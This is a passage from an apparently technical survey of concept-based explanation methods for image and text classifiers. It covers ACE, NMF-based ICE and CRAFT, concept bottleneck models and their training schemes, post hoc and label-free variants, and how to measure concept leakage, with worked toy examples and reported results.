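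The method also works on text, which ACE's experiments did not cover. For a film-review classifier, four concepts made of ten-word fragments reached a completeness of 0.97. Adding five fragments from the harshest concept to each review lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding fragments from the most enthusiastic concept raised it to 0.678. This confirms that the fragments affect the classifier's score, though adding "awful" to a review would probably have a similar effect on any such classifier.

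A complete set of concepts can still be a poor explanation. The zebra score in the toy layer is a weighted sum of the two units, so the units are enough to reproduce it exactly, even though the first one mixes stripes with grass. Yeh and colleagues recognise that if a complete set makes no sense to people, the model may be using concepts that are hard to explain.

### Factorising the activations

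Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, object that ACE's clusters cannot be run back through the model to see how much was lost. Their method, ICE, feeds whole photographs into the model and uses the grid of activations at a late layer. Each position in the grid already describes one region of the picture, so ICE does not need to cut, resize or pad pieces of the image with grey.

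ICE stacks the activations from all positions into a table and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

activations ≈ coefficients × concept directions

This is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), in which no entry of either smaller table may be negative, so concepts can add to each other but never cancel out. The algorithm usually alternates between the two tables, finding the best coefficients with the directions fixed, then improving the directions with the coefficients fixed, until the error stops falling.

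We can do one such step by hand for image C, keeping the directions fixed at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Only the second direction contributes to the second unit, so its coefficient must be 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1. It also contributes 0.6 of the first unit's 1.6, which leaves 1 for the first direction, so that coefficient is 1 too. Image C is therefore one part stripes and one part grass, a mixture that k-means could not represent.

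But other directions fit equally well:

| Image | Activations | Coefficients for (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | Coefficients for (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stripes only | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| B, grass only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 and 1 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| C, both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 and 1 | 1.6 and 0.8 |
| D, neither | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Both versions rebuild every image perfectly, as would a version with any second direction between those two. ICE weights each concept by how much its direction changes the class score. The second concept gets a weight of 1 in the first version and −0.25 in the second. The two kinds of probe disagreed over grass in the same way. Both versions are complete and reproduce every zebra score. Preferring fewer non-zero coefficients would favour the first version, which has four, over the second, which has five.

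Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with k-means and principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions along which the data vary most. They showed 157 people a highlighted region of a picture and asked which of five concepts it belonged to, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) later measured how well each method rebuilds the activations of ResNet50, and how much the method's concepts change across different subsets of the images.

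| | k-means | PCA | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts per activation | Exactly one | A mixture, with positive and negative amounts | A mixture, with positive amounts only |
| Correct matches by people, across three tests | 45–79% | 38–57% | 63–81% |
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Change between subsets (lower is steadier) | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

NMF looks like a sensible compromise. The stronger argument for choosing it over k-means is that it loses less information, since its lead in the matching task was statistically significant in only one of the three tests.

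### Crops, sub-concepts and random masks

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, also use NMF, but apply it to random rectangular crops, which they enlarge to the full input size. Modern classifiers are often trained on crops, so these should resemble the training data more than grey-padded pieces do. CRAFT averages the activations over each crop before factorising, so a concept doesn't depend on where in the crop it appears. ICE's formula uses the same directions at every position, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that ICE would treat grass at the top and at the bottom of a picture as different concepts.

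If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer to find sub-concepts. In an intruder test with five crops, all from the same class, machine-learning experts were right 70 per cent of the time for concepts and 75 per cent for sub-concepts. Other participants scored 61 and 67 per cent, and only their improvement was statistically significant. These scores are well below ACE's 99 per cent, but the tests used different images and kinds of intruder.

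CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score with a Sobol index, the share of the variation in the model's output that is due to each concept. To estimate it, CRAFT multiplies each concept's coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the model and records how the output changes. For image C, with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), stripes get 0.8 and grass 0.2, so the index reflects the size of an effect, which the TCAV score doesn't measure. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second concept's share drops to 0.004, so a better importance score can't make up for a different choice of directions.

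ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT traced the mistake to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", which are common in pictures of people shovelling.

Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people learn to predict a model's answers. They scored each method by dividing the accuracy of people who had seen its explanations by the accuracy of people who had seen none. For a husky-or-wolf classifier with a known bias, CRAFT scored 1.53 and ACE 1.15. For fossil leaves, the scores were 1.15 and 1.05. For two species of fox, they were 0.87 and 0.78, so people did worse with the explanations than without.

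### Reconstruction and the model's answer

A small error in the rebuilt activations can change the class score a lot if it falls on a unit with a large weight. In the toy layer, an error of 0.1 changes the zebra score by 0.2 in the first unit but by only 0.025 in the second. NMF penalises the two errors equally. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that the classifier ResNet-34 had labelled correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. Accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100 to 40 per cent.

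The FACE method adds a penalty to the factorisation for any difference between the model's predictions before and after reconstruction. It kept accuracy at 100 per cent for every class in this test, which is unsurprising because the penalty targets this difference. It also changed the explanations, ranking the fur first for "rabbit" where CRAFT had ranked the head first.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, give the general relation, with each error measured as a typical distance:

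completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The fidelity error is the change in the output when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. The completeness error is the smallest error achievable by any method of computing the output from the concepts. L is the maximum rate at which the output can change with the activations, about 2.02 for the zebra score. Good reconstruction therefore limits the change in the output, but when L is large the limit may be too loose to be useful. Even zero reconstruction error doesn't determine which of the two versions of grass to choose.

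### Discovery in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use NMF to explain image classifiers, as in FACE, while *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* keeps k-means but drops the separate segmentation step. For language models, much of the work now uses sparse autoencoders, which fit the same general formula as these methods. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces the development from TCAV through ACE and completeness scores to sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the Gemma models.

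Naming the discovered concepts has also become more automatic. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a pretrained image encoder and selects the images in which each concept is strongest. A vision-language model describes these images, and another language model condenses the descriptions into candidate names.

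## What happens when every prediction must pass through named concepts?

The methods described so far look for concepts in a finished model, which may never have learned the ones people care about. With a concept bottleneck model (CBM), people choose the concepts first. The model has to predict those concepts from the input and then compute its answer from the predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this approach, which had lost ground when ordinary neural networks became more accurate. They write it as two functions, one inside the other:

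answer = f(g(input))

The function g turns the input into one number per concept, and f turns those numbers into the answer. Converting an ordinary network requires resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty when a unit's output differs from its concept label. People must label the concepts in the training data, but not in new inputs.

In the zebra example, one unit would stand for stripes and the other for grass, and the score would be 2 × stripes + 1 × grass. Image C has both, so it scores 3. Suppose an expert notices that the "grass" is really a green carpet. She changes the grass unit from 1 to 0, and the score drops to 2. In the original toy layer, grass had no unit of its own, so she would have had to subtract (0.6, 0.8) from the activations.

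Such a correction changes the model's estimate of a concept, and the concept need not cause the outcome being predicted. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a swollen knee may be a good sign of arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's estimate of the swelling can therefore improve the diagnosis, even if reducing the swelling would not help the patient's arthritis.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

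Training adjusts a network to minimize its loss, a number that measures its errors. A CBM has one loss for the concepts and another for the answer, and Koh and colleagues compare three ways to combine them.

In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the inputs, while f separately learns to predict the answer from the *true* concept labels. Sequential training produces the same g, but f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise a weighted sum:

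joint loss = answer loss + λ × sum of the concept losses

If λ is close to 0, the concept labels have little effect on training and the result is an ordinary network. A very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training.

Suppose that g in the toy model underestimates grass, outputting 0.5 whenever grass is present. Independent training gives grass its correct weight of 1, so image C scores 2.5, and correcting the grass unit to 1 gives the right score of 3. Sequential training compensates for the underestimate by giving grass a weight of 2. Image C then scores 3 without correction, but correcting the grass unit to 1 raises the score to 4. Adapting to concept errors improves the model's uncorrected predictions, but fixing those errors then makes the predictions worse. Joint training can adapt further because it can also change what the concept units output. This allows leakage,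 where a unit carries information beyond the concept in its name.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested all three schemes on two tasks. The first uses 36,369 knee x-rays from 4,172 patients, and the model must grade arthritis severity from 0 to 3. The ten concepts are features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, which radiologists had already graded. Eight more were available, but each was absent from at least 95 per cent of the training images. The network couldn't learn them, and including them made the severity grades less accurate.

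The second task is to identify the species of bird in 11,788 photographs. There are 200 possible species, and the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black. Crowdworkers' attribute labels were unreliable, so the researchers took a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label.

| Model | Knees: typical error in grade (RMSE) | Birds: wrong species |
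|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck doesn't reduce performance on the knee task. On the bird task, it lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by over 6 with the other two schemes. The network in the last row is arguably a fairer comparison because it learned from the same concept labels, and it beats the joint bottleneck on the bird task by 3.7 points. But its answer doesn't depend on its concept predictions, so correcting them can't change the answer.

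Concept labels can also replace some of the training data. With about a quarter of the x-rays, the sequential bottleneck was as accurate as the ordinary network with all of them. Koh and colleagues derive a bound that suggests why, for linear regression with many examples and an answer that depends on the input only through the concepts:

excess error of the bottleneck ÷ excess error of the ordinary model ≤ ((k/d) × answer noise + concept noise) ÷ (answer noise + concept noise)

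Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and "noise" means variance. With 10 concepts, 100 input values and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, the bound is 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.18. Knee x-rays and deep networks don't meet these assumptions, so the formula is only a hint that bottlenecks should work well with few, cleanly labelled concepts.

A further experiment tested whether bottlenecks rely less on accidental clues. The researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background and swapped the backgrounds at test time. The ordinary network misclassified 63 per cent of the birds, and the bottlenecks 48 to 50 per cent. Several species share each attribute, so each attribute appears against several backgrounds, and the background is a poor clue to it. Koh and colleagues warn that a different set of concepts might not help.

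### Correcting concepts at test time

To measure how much corrections help, Koh and colleagues replaced the model's concept predictions with the true labels, as an expert might. For the knees, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with those whose correction had helped most on separate data. Two corrections reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent bottleneck had a slightly higher error than the other two before any corrections and a lower error than both after all ten concepts were corrected, as in the toy model.

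Corrections can also make predictions slightly worse, as happened for the knees when the researchers lowered λ to 0.01 and replaced the predicted concepts with their true values. When they replaced the small network used for f with a single weighted sum, accuracy before corrections was similar, but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why. So a bottleneck's accuracy, on the answer or on the concepts, doesn't show how well it will respond to an expert's corrections.

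For the bird data, f receives raw scores in the sequential and joint models, with no fixed value for "present", so the researchers used the 95th percentile of each unit's training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also corrected related attributes as a group, such as those for wing colour, since a person would simply name the colour. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. A joint model that passed on probabilities instead of raw scores responded better to corrections, but its error without them was 22.4 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for the raw-score version.

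I would put more weight on the knee results than on the bird results, because all birds of a species share the same labels. A "corrected" attribute therefore partly describes the species the model is supposed to guess, not just the bird in the picture. The researchers limited the problem by using only attributes visible in the photograph, and they call the results optimistic. No real expert took part in either task.

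### Which concept should the model ask about?

An expert's time is limited, and a fixed order wastes some of it on concepts that the model already predicts well. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose the next question separately for each image. They give every remaining concept a priority:

priority = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept prediction, which is highest when the model gives the concept a probability of one half. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the currently predicted answer once the concept's value is known. Cost is the price of asking about the concept. The researchers tune the weights on these three terms using separate data. If the toy model is 95 per cent sure of stripes and 50 per cent sure of grass, the entropies are 0.29 and 1 bit. Uncertainty alone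 would favour asking about grass, even though stripes count for twice as much in the score.

They tested the rule on the knees, the birds and a set of chest x-rays. For the chest x-rays, they assigned effort scores of 1, 3 and 10 to concepts that were easy, moderately hard and very hard to label. The rule beat a fixed order on all three datasets. The size of the gain is less clear, because the paper's abstract reports 5 to 10 per cent over competitive baselines after five questions, while its results section reports 20 to 25 per cent over any fixed order. On the knees, a more complex reinforcement learning method did slightly better after the first few questions.

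For one photograph of a bird, the questions in the fixed order were about the bill shape and wing colour, which were easy to see. Under the new rule, they were about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. These questions are sensible for someone who saw the bird, but a person with only the photograph couldn't answer them. The simulated expert could, because its answers came from the species labels.

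### The price of a bottleneck

CBMs have practical drawbacks largely unrelated to their benchmark accuracy. Someone must label every concept in the training data, and few datasets come with such labels. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, regard this human effort as the main limit on scale. The network also needs retraining, which rules out the method for anyone who wants to explain a model already in use.

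An incomplete list of concepts is a more basic problem. If the toy bottleneck has a unit for stripes but none for grass, it can't distinguish A from C, or B from D. At best, it can give each pair its average score, which is 2.5 for A and C and 0.5 for B and D. Training can't fix this as long as the stripes unit encodes only stripes.

### Adding the bottleneck afterwards

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid retraining by building the bottleneck on top of a finished network. They use a support vector machine to compute a concept activation vector (CAV) for each concept from 50 pairs of images, which need not come from the network's training data. The value of a concept is the dot product of the activations and the CAV, divided by the CAV's squared length. A linear classifier with few non-zero weights then predicts the answer from these values. On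 the birds, an ordinary CBM needed 20 times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy.

In the toy layer, the widest-margin CAVs are (0.8, −0.6) for stripes and (0, 1) for grass:

| Image | Stripes value | Grass value | 2.5 × stripes + 1.25 × grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stripes only | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| B, grass only | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C, both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 |
| D, neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each value depends only on its own concept, and setting grass to 0 in image C gives the correct score of 2. TCAV gave the wrong result with the same grass CAV because it uses the vector to change an image's activations, whereas a bottleneck uses the vector to detect a concept.

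The directions that stripes and grass actually add, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), do worse here. They can also reproduce all four scores, but only with weights of about 2.19 for stripes and −0.31 for grass, so setting image C's grass value to 0 would raise its score from 3 to 3.5. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists probe weights, differences of means and matrix factorisation as alternative ways to obtain the concept vectors, but these methods are not interchangeable if someone will correct the concepts.

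Even meaningless vectors can reproduce the scores. With the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), weights of 1.75 and 2.25 give the right score for every image, whatever the vectors are named. More generally, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that a linear classifier can approximate the original predictions from a large enough concept layer, even if the layer's weights are random. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) turns this into a test, in which researchers freeze random concept vectors and train only the final classifier. High accuracy in a post hoc CBM is therefore weak evidence that its concepts mean what their names suggest.

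Accuracy falls when the concept list is too short. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' bottleneck reached 52 per cent, against 70 per cent for the original network. Eight medical concepts were nearly enough on one set of skin lesions, where the score for separating malignant from benign lesions (AUROC; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.963 to 0.947. On a second set it fell from 0.821 to 0.736, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the bottleneck matched the original.

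### The residual path

To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second route from the activations to the answer. They train the bottleneck first, freeze it, and then train a linear predictor to supply whatever the concepts missed:

prediction = prediction from the concepts + residual computed from all the activations

This brought CIFAR-100 back to 68 per cent and the second set of skin lesions to 0.801. In the toy bottleneck that lacks grass, adding a residual of 1.25 times the second unit minus 0.5 makes every score correct again. Grass again raises the score by 1, but it does so through the residual, where grass is not named and there is no unit to correct.

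The residual may undo people's corrections. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on photographs in which a class always appeared with an irrelevant object, such as tables with dogs, and tested them on photographs without it. Setting the object's weight for that class to 0 and rescaling the other weights raised accuracy from 65.6 to 75.0 per cent, averaged over ten such cases. With the residual path, the same edit raised accuracy only from 65.7 to 71.3 per cent, probably because the residual still responded to the irrelevant object.

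However, in a second experiment, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers chose which of a class's ten most heavily weighted concepts to delete. They took about 34 seconds per model and improved accuracy by 9.9 points in models without a residual path and 9.4 points in models with one. Deleting the same number of concepts at random made both kinds of model worse. The damage from a residual path seems to depend on how much of the unwanted concept ends up in it.

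*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), by a separate group, tested the residual on datasets where simple post hoc CBMs had responded poorly to corrections. The residual improved accuracy slightly but had no significant effect on how much the corrections helped. The paper's own method, which fine-tunes an ordinary network to respond to corrections, did better than post hoc CBMs with or without the residual, though the group that designed the method also chose the comparison.

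### Bottlenecks without human labels

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) remove the labelling altogether. They ask GPT-3, a language model, to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then delete long phrases, near-synonyms, concepts too close to a class name, and concepts that hardly appear in the training images.

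They use CLIP in place of human labels. CLIP is a model trained on images and captions that can score how well a phrase fits a picture. Each concept unit is a weighted sum of the already trained network's activations. Training adjusts the weights so that the unit's value is high on the same images where CLIP's score for the concept is high. The method cubes the unit's values and CLIP's scores before comparing them, so that the strongest matches count most, and drops any unit that still matches CLIP too weakly after training. A final layer computes the prediction from the remaining units, using only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

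On ImageNet, the model with 4,505 named concepts was 72.0 per cent accurate, compared with 76.1 per cent for the original network. An ordinary network with an equally sparse final layer reached 74.4 per cent, so the concepts account for only part of the drop in accuracy. Once the activations were saved, training took less than four hours on every dataset tested.

A sparse list of weights also lets people correct individual mistakes. The model classified one picture as a "poke bonnet" because the unit for "a hat" was wrongly active, and setting that unit to 0 changed the prediction to the correct label, "strainer". By editing ten weights in the final layer, Oikarinen and colleagues corrected the predictions for 38 validation images but made 17 others wrong. Other mistakes could not be fixed this way. For example, two species of snake may differ only in a pattern too fine to put into words,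 so no concept on the list can separate them.

This approach gives up a human check on the concepts. The unit for "a hat" represents whatever CLIP associates with that phrase, and CLIP recognizes everyday objects much better than, say, the blue-white veils that dermatologists look for in melanomas. Oikarinen and colleagues themselves recommend the older methods for medical datasets with expert labels. *Concepts from Representations* finds concepts in the network's own activations, so a bottleneck built from them depends less on GPT-3's suggestions.

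### More than one number per concept

*Concept Embedding Models* (2022), by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, keeps the human labels but widens the bottleneck. For each concept, the model computes two vectors from the input, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability:

concept embedding = p × "present" vector + (1 − p) × "absent" vector

The answer depends on all the mixed vectors. To correct a concept, an expert sets p to 0 or 1, so that the model uses only one of the two vectors. The extra room in the vectors can make up for an incomplete list of concepts, because the "grass" vector can differ between a lawn and a savannah, and a savannah is a useful clue that the animal is a zebra.

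But then grass no longer affects the answer through a single number with a single weight. An expert who confirms that there is grass also passes on everything else in the "present" vector, whether she knows about it or not. Sinha and Zhang write in their survey that concept embeddings make models respond better to corrections and more robust to small changes in the input, but they don't say that embeddings prevent leakage.

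### Images and text in 2025 and 2026

Two recent designs replace the final classifier of an ordinary CBM, which has fixed weights for a fixed set of classes. *Chat-CBM* (2025) passes the predicted concepts to a frozen language model, which infers the answer. Its reported accuracy is higher than that of standard CBMs on the bird dataset and on a set of animal photographs. On a third dataset, PBC, standard CBMs were accurate but, unlike Chat-CBM, barely responded to corrections. On datasets without concept labels, Chat-CBM was less accurate than two competing methods when all three had the full training data.

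Shi and colleagues add two concept layers to CLIP, one for images and one for text. Each produces a list of concept strengths. The model multiplies matching entries, adds up the largest products and scales the total by the lengths of the two lists. Users can add a class just by typing its name. When each decision could draw on about five concepts, the model's average accuracy over four datasets was 71.1 per cent. The abstract's figure of a 23-point improvement over existing methods compares this with the average of four competitors, one of which scored 19 per cent. The model beat the best of them, VLG-CBM, by 2.5 points on average but was less accurate on the birds.

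The bottleneck most clearly reduces accuracy on classes the model hasn't trained on. With a general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts, the model identified 36.3 per cent of the birds, while CLIP without a bottleneck identified 62.3 per cent. Shi and colleagues suspect the vocabulary lacks the attributes that distinguish one bird from another.

They also tested corrections on a large scale. Strengthening the concepts labelled as present raised accuracy on ImageNet from 81.7 to 87.1 per cent, whereas strengthening randomly reassigned concepts as a control lowered it to 81.1, so it matters which units one strengthens. But the labels came from an object detector that searched each training image only for concepts listed for its true class. If the test images were labelled the same way, the labels gave the model a strong hint about the correct class, and the control would not reveal this.

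### Language models with concept layers

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applied concept bottlenecks to larger text datasets. An earlier method had GPT-4 label the concepts in every text, which limited its tests to 250 samples per dataset. The newer method, CB-LLM, labels concepts by comparing numerical representations of the text and the concept, and its developers report results on datasets with over 500,000 texts. They also apply it to models that generate text. *Concept Layers* (2025), which proposes a competing method, points out that CB-LLM still needs another language model to list the concepts, and that each bottleneck serves one task and sits only at the last layer.

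Guide Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has since built a general language model around the idea. *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a model with about 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (pieces of text), that can trace each token it generates to the prompt, to human-understandable concepts and to its training data. The company claims that the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data, and that users can suppress or amplify a concept without retraining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's summary of its technical report from June, claims that capability and interpretability improved together as the company increased the computing power for training a thousandfold.

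These results come from Guide Labs, the model's developer. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the concept module as a bottleneck that forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts, but the bottleneck is looser than Koh and colleagues' version. Guide Labs' software documentation mentions a "small correction term" for reconstruction, which may act like a residual path. The company also reports, in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), that the model learned thousands of concepts nobody had trained it to learn, such as British spelling and broken Unicode characters. People named these concepts after training, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

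The model has had little outside scrutiny. An engineer writing for the Japanese company Classmethod ran it on his own hardware for *Can You See What's Inside?*, which confirms that the release works but does not test whether its explanations are right. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues without experimental evidence that training the units to match labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Guide Labs' examples, in which suppressing a concept removed it from the output, count against the strongest form of this objection. To settle the matter, someone outside the company would have to suppress many named concepts, compare the effects with those of suppressing random ones, and measure how much of each prediction comes from the correction term and the unlabelled concepts.

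## Does a concept unit carry only the concept it is named after?

Training a concept bottleneck requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop the unit from encoding other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a unit could in principle encode the entire input and still meet this requirement.

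Suppose a model has to tell zebras from tigers using a bottleneck with a single unit, "striped". Both animals are striped, so the concept label is 1 for every photograph. The unit's value is 0.9 for the zebra and 0.8 for the tiger, both good predictions of "striped". But if the second part of the model, f, answers "zebra" above 0.85 and "tiger" below, it gets both animals right by using something other than stripes, perhaps colour. If an expert then correctly confirms that the tiger is striped and sets the unit to 1, the model's answer changes from "tiger" to "zebra".

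Joint training encourages this leakage. The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct value. If the unit reads 0.9 for both animals, the concept loss is 0.105 per image, and f cannot tell them apart, so the answer loss is 0.693. Lowering the tiger's reading to 0.8 raises the average concept loss to 0.164 but lets the answer loss fall almost to zero. The leaky readings therefore give a lower joint loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 12. A larger λ may only shrink the gap between the readings, since 0.90 and 0.89 raise the concept loss even less and a steeper f can still separate them.

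If the list also included "orange", f could use that unit and would gain nothing from the gap in the "striped" readings. Leakage helps prediction most when the list of concepts is incomplete.

In sequential training, the first part of the model, g, is trained without the task labels. It may still output a lower value for a tiger's fainter stripes, which f then learns to use. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels, which are 1 for both animals, so nothing in its training would lead it to put a threshold at 0.85.

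### Bottlenecks with one concept

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested how much a single unit can carry. They trained bottlenecks on the knee x-rays from Koh and colleagues' study, each with only one of the ten medical concepts. For comparison, they predicted the arthritis grade from that concept's true label alone. The table gives the typical error in the grade, with the one-concept errors averaged over the ten concepts.

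| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Prediction from the true labels | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, one unit did nearly as well as ten, and far better than the true value of its concept would allow. Most of the information it passed on was therefore not about the concept it is named after. The sequential bottleneck had a lower error than the true labels for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other, which is what a small amount of leakage would produce. Margeloiu and colleagues, however, consider the sequential and independent results similar to those from the true labels.

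### Leakage from concepts that don't matter

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed more clearly that leakage can occur without joint training. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all the fours and fives from the data, so both concept labels were always "no" and carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even. They trained g first and f afterwards. The model reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

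A predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the classifier's boundary, so it carries information about the image even when the yes-or-no prediction never changes. The "4" unit's output correlated with the images' position along the direction in which they varied most (−0.72), and that position alone was enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86 per cent of the time.

Concepts with no meaning can also give high accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of pixel values with random planes and used the side each image fell on as a "concept". With 100 of these concepts, f reached 92 per cent on a similar task using the predicted probabilities and 78 per cent using the yes-or-no values. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the concepts, as it was for post hoc bottlenecks.

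They also tested an incomplete list of concepts. The data had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were present. Any two concepts determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, a guess is right half the time, so accuracy with two concepts should be at most 75 per cent. A jointly trained bottleneck with units for only two concepts exceeded 90 per cent. Either unit could also predict the missing concept, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

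Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't stop the named units from carrying more than their own concepts. Across repeated runs, the spare unit predicted the missing concept with an average AUROC of 0.4 ± 0.4, which the researchers interpreted as a failure to pick it up consistently. But an AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, so in some runs the spare unit may have encoded the concept with its sign reversed.

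### Where in the picture a concept prediction looks

A unit named "leg colour" should respond to the bird's legs. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to see which parts of a bird photograph affected each concept prediction. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and three saliency methods all missed the leg for "leg colour". Both joint and independent bottlenecks had this problem, so training the concept predictor g without the task labels does not solve it.

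This is probably partly because all birds of a species share the same labels, so a network that recognises the species by its head can predict the leg colour without using the legs. The saliency maps may also be wrong, and the researchers suspect that existing methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

Covering part of an image can test whether a concept unit depends on the concept it is named after, without using saliency maps. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment by Raman and colleagues, who masked the region showing a concept and found that bottlenecks still produced values for it. This isn't always a fault, since a birdwatcher might also infer the colour of hidden legs from the rest of the bird. But a doctor who reads "bone spur" in a model's explanation will assume that the model detected a spur in the x-ray, when it may have inferred one from the severity of other signs.

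### How to measure leakage

The accuracy of the answers and of the concepts can both look fine in a leaky model. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model scores a picture as "male" partly because its unit for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team. Most recent measures therefore compare the predicted concepts with the true ones and ask which tell more about the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of benchmarks for bottlenecks, uses a measure called concept-task leakage:

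concept-task leakage = average over concepts of [I(predicted concept; answer) − I(true concept; answer)]

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another:

I(A; B) = sum over all pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))]

If zebras and tigers are equally common, the predicted concept value and the animal form two pairs, (0.9, zebra) and (0.8, tiger), each with probability 0.5. Each pair contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 0.5, so the predicted value carries 1 bit of information about the animal. The true label is 1 for both animals, so each pair contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0. The leakage is the difference, 1 bit, which is all the information needed to tell the two animals apart. A companion measure, inter-concept leakage, compares how much information two predicted concepts carry about each other with how much their true values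 carry.

In one training run of each design, *Measuring What Matters* found a concept-task leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.108 for a design that represents each concept as a probability distribution. A fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model relies on its concepts.

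The subtraction can also understate leakage. A unit that often mispredicts its concept loses information about the answer, and this loss can offset the information it leaks.

Real concept readings are continuous, so the probabilities in the formula have to be estimated. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a related measure and find that its stability depends on the classifier used for the estimate. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable, though they tested it mainly on synthetic data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* avoids estimating information by training one linear classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. Its score is the second classifier's lead in F1 score (a measure of accuracy), averaged as more concepts are added. The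 score detects only leaks that a linear classifier can use.

### Hard concepts and dependent concepts

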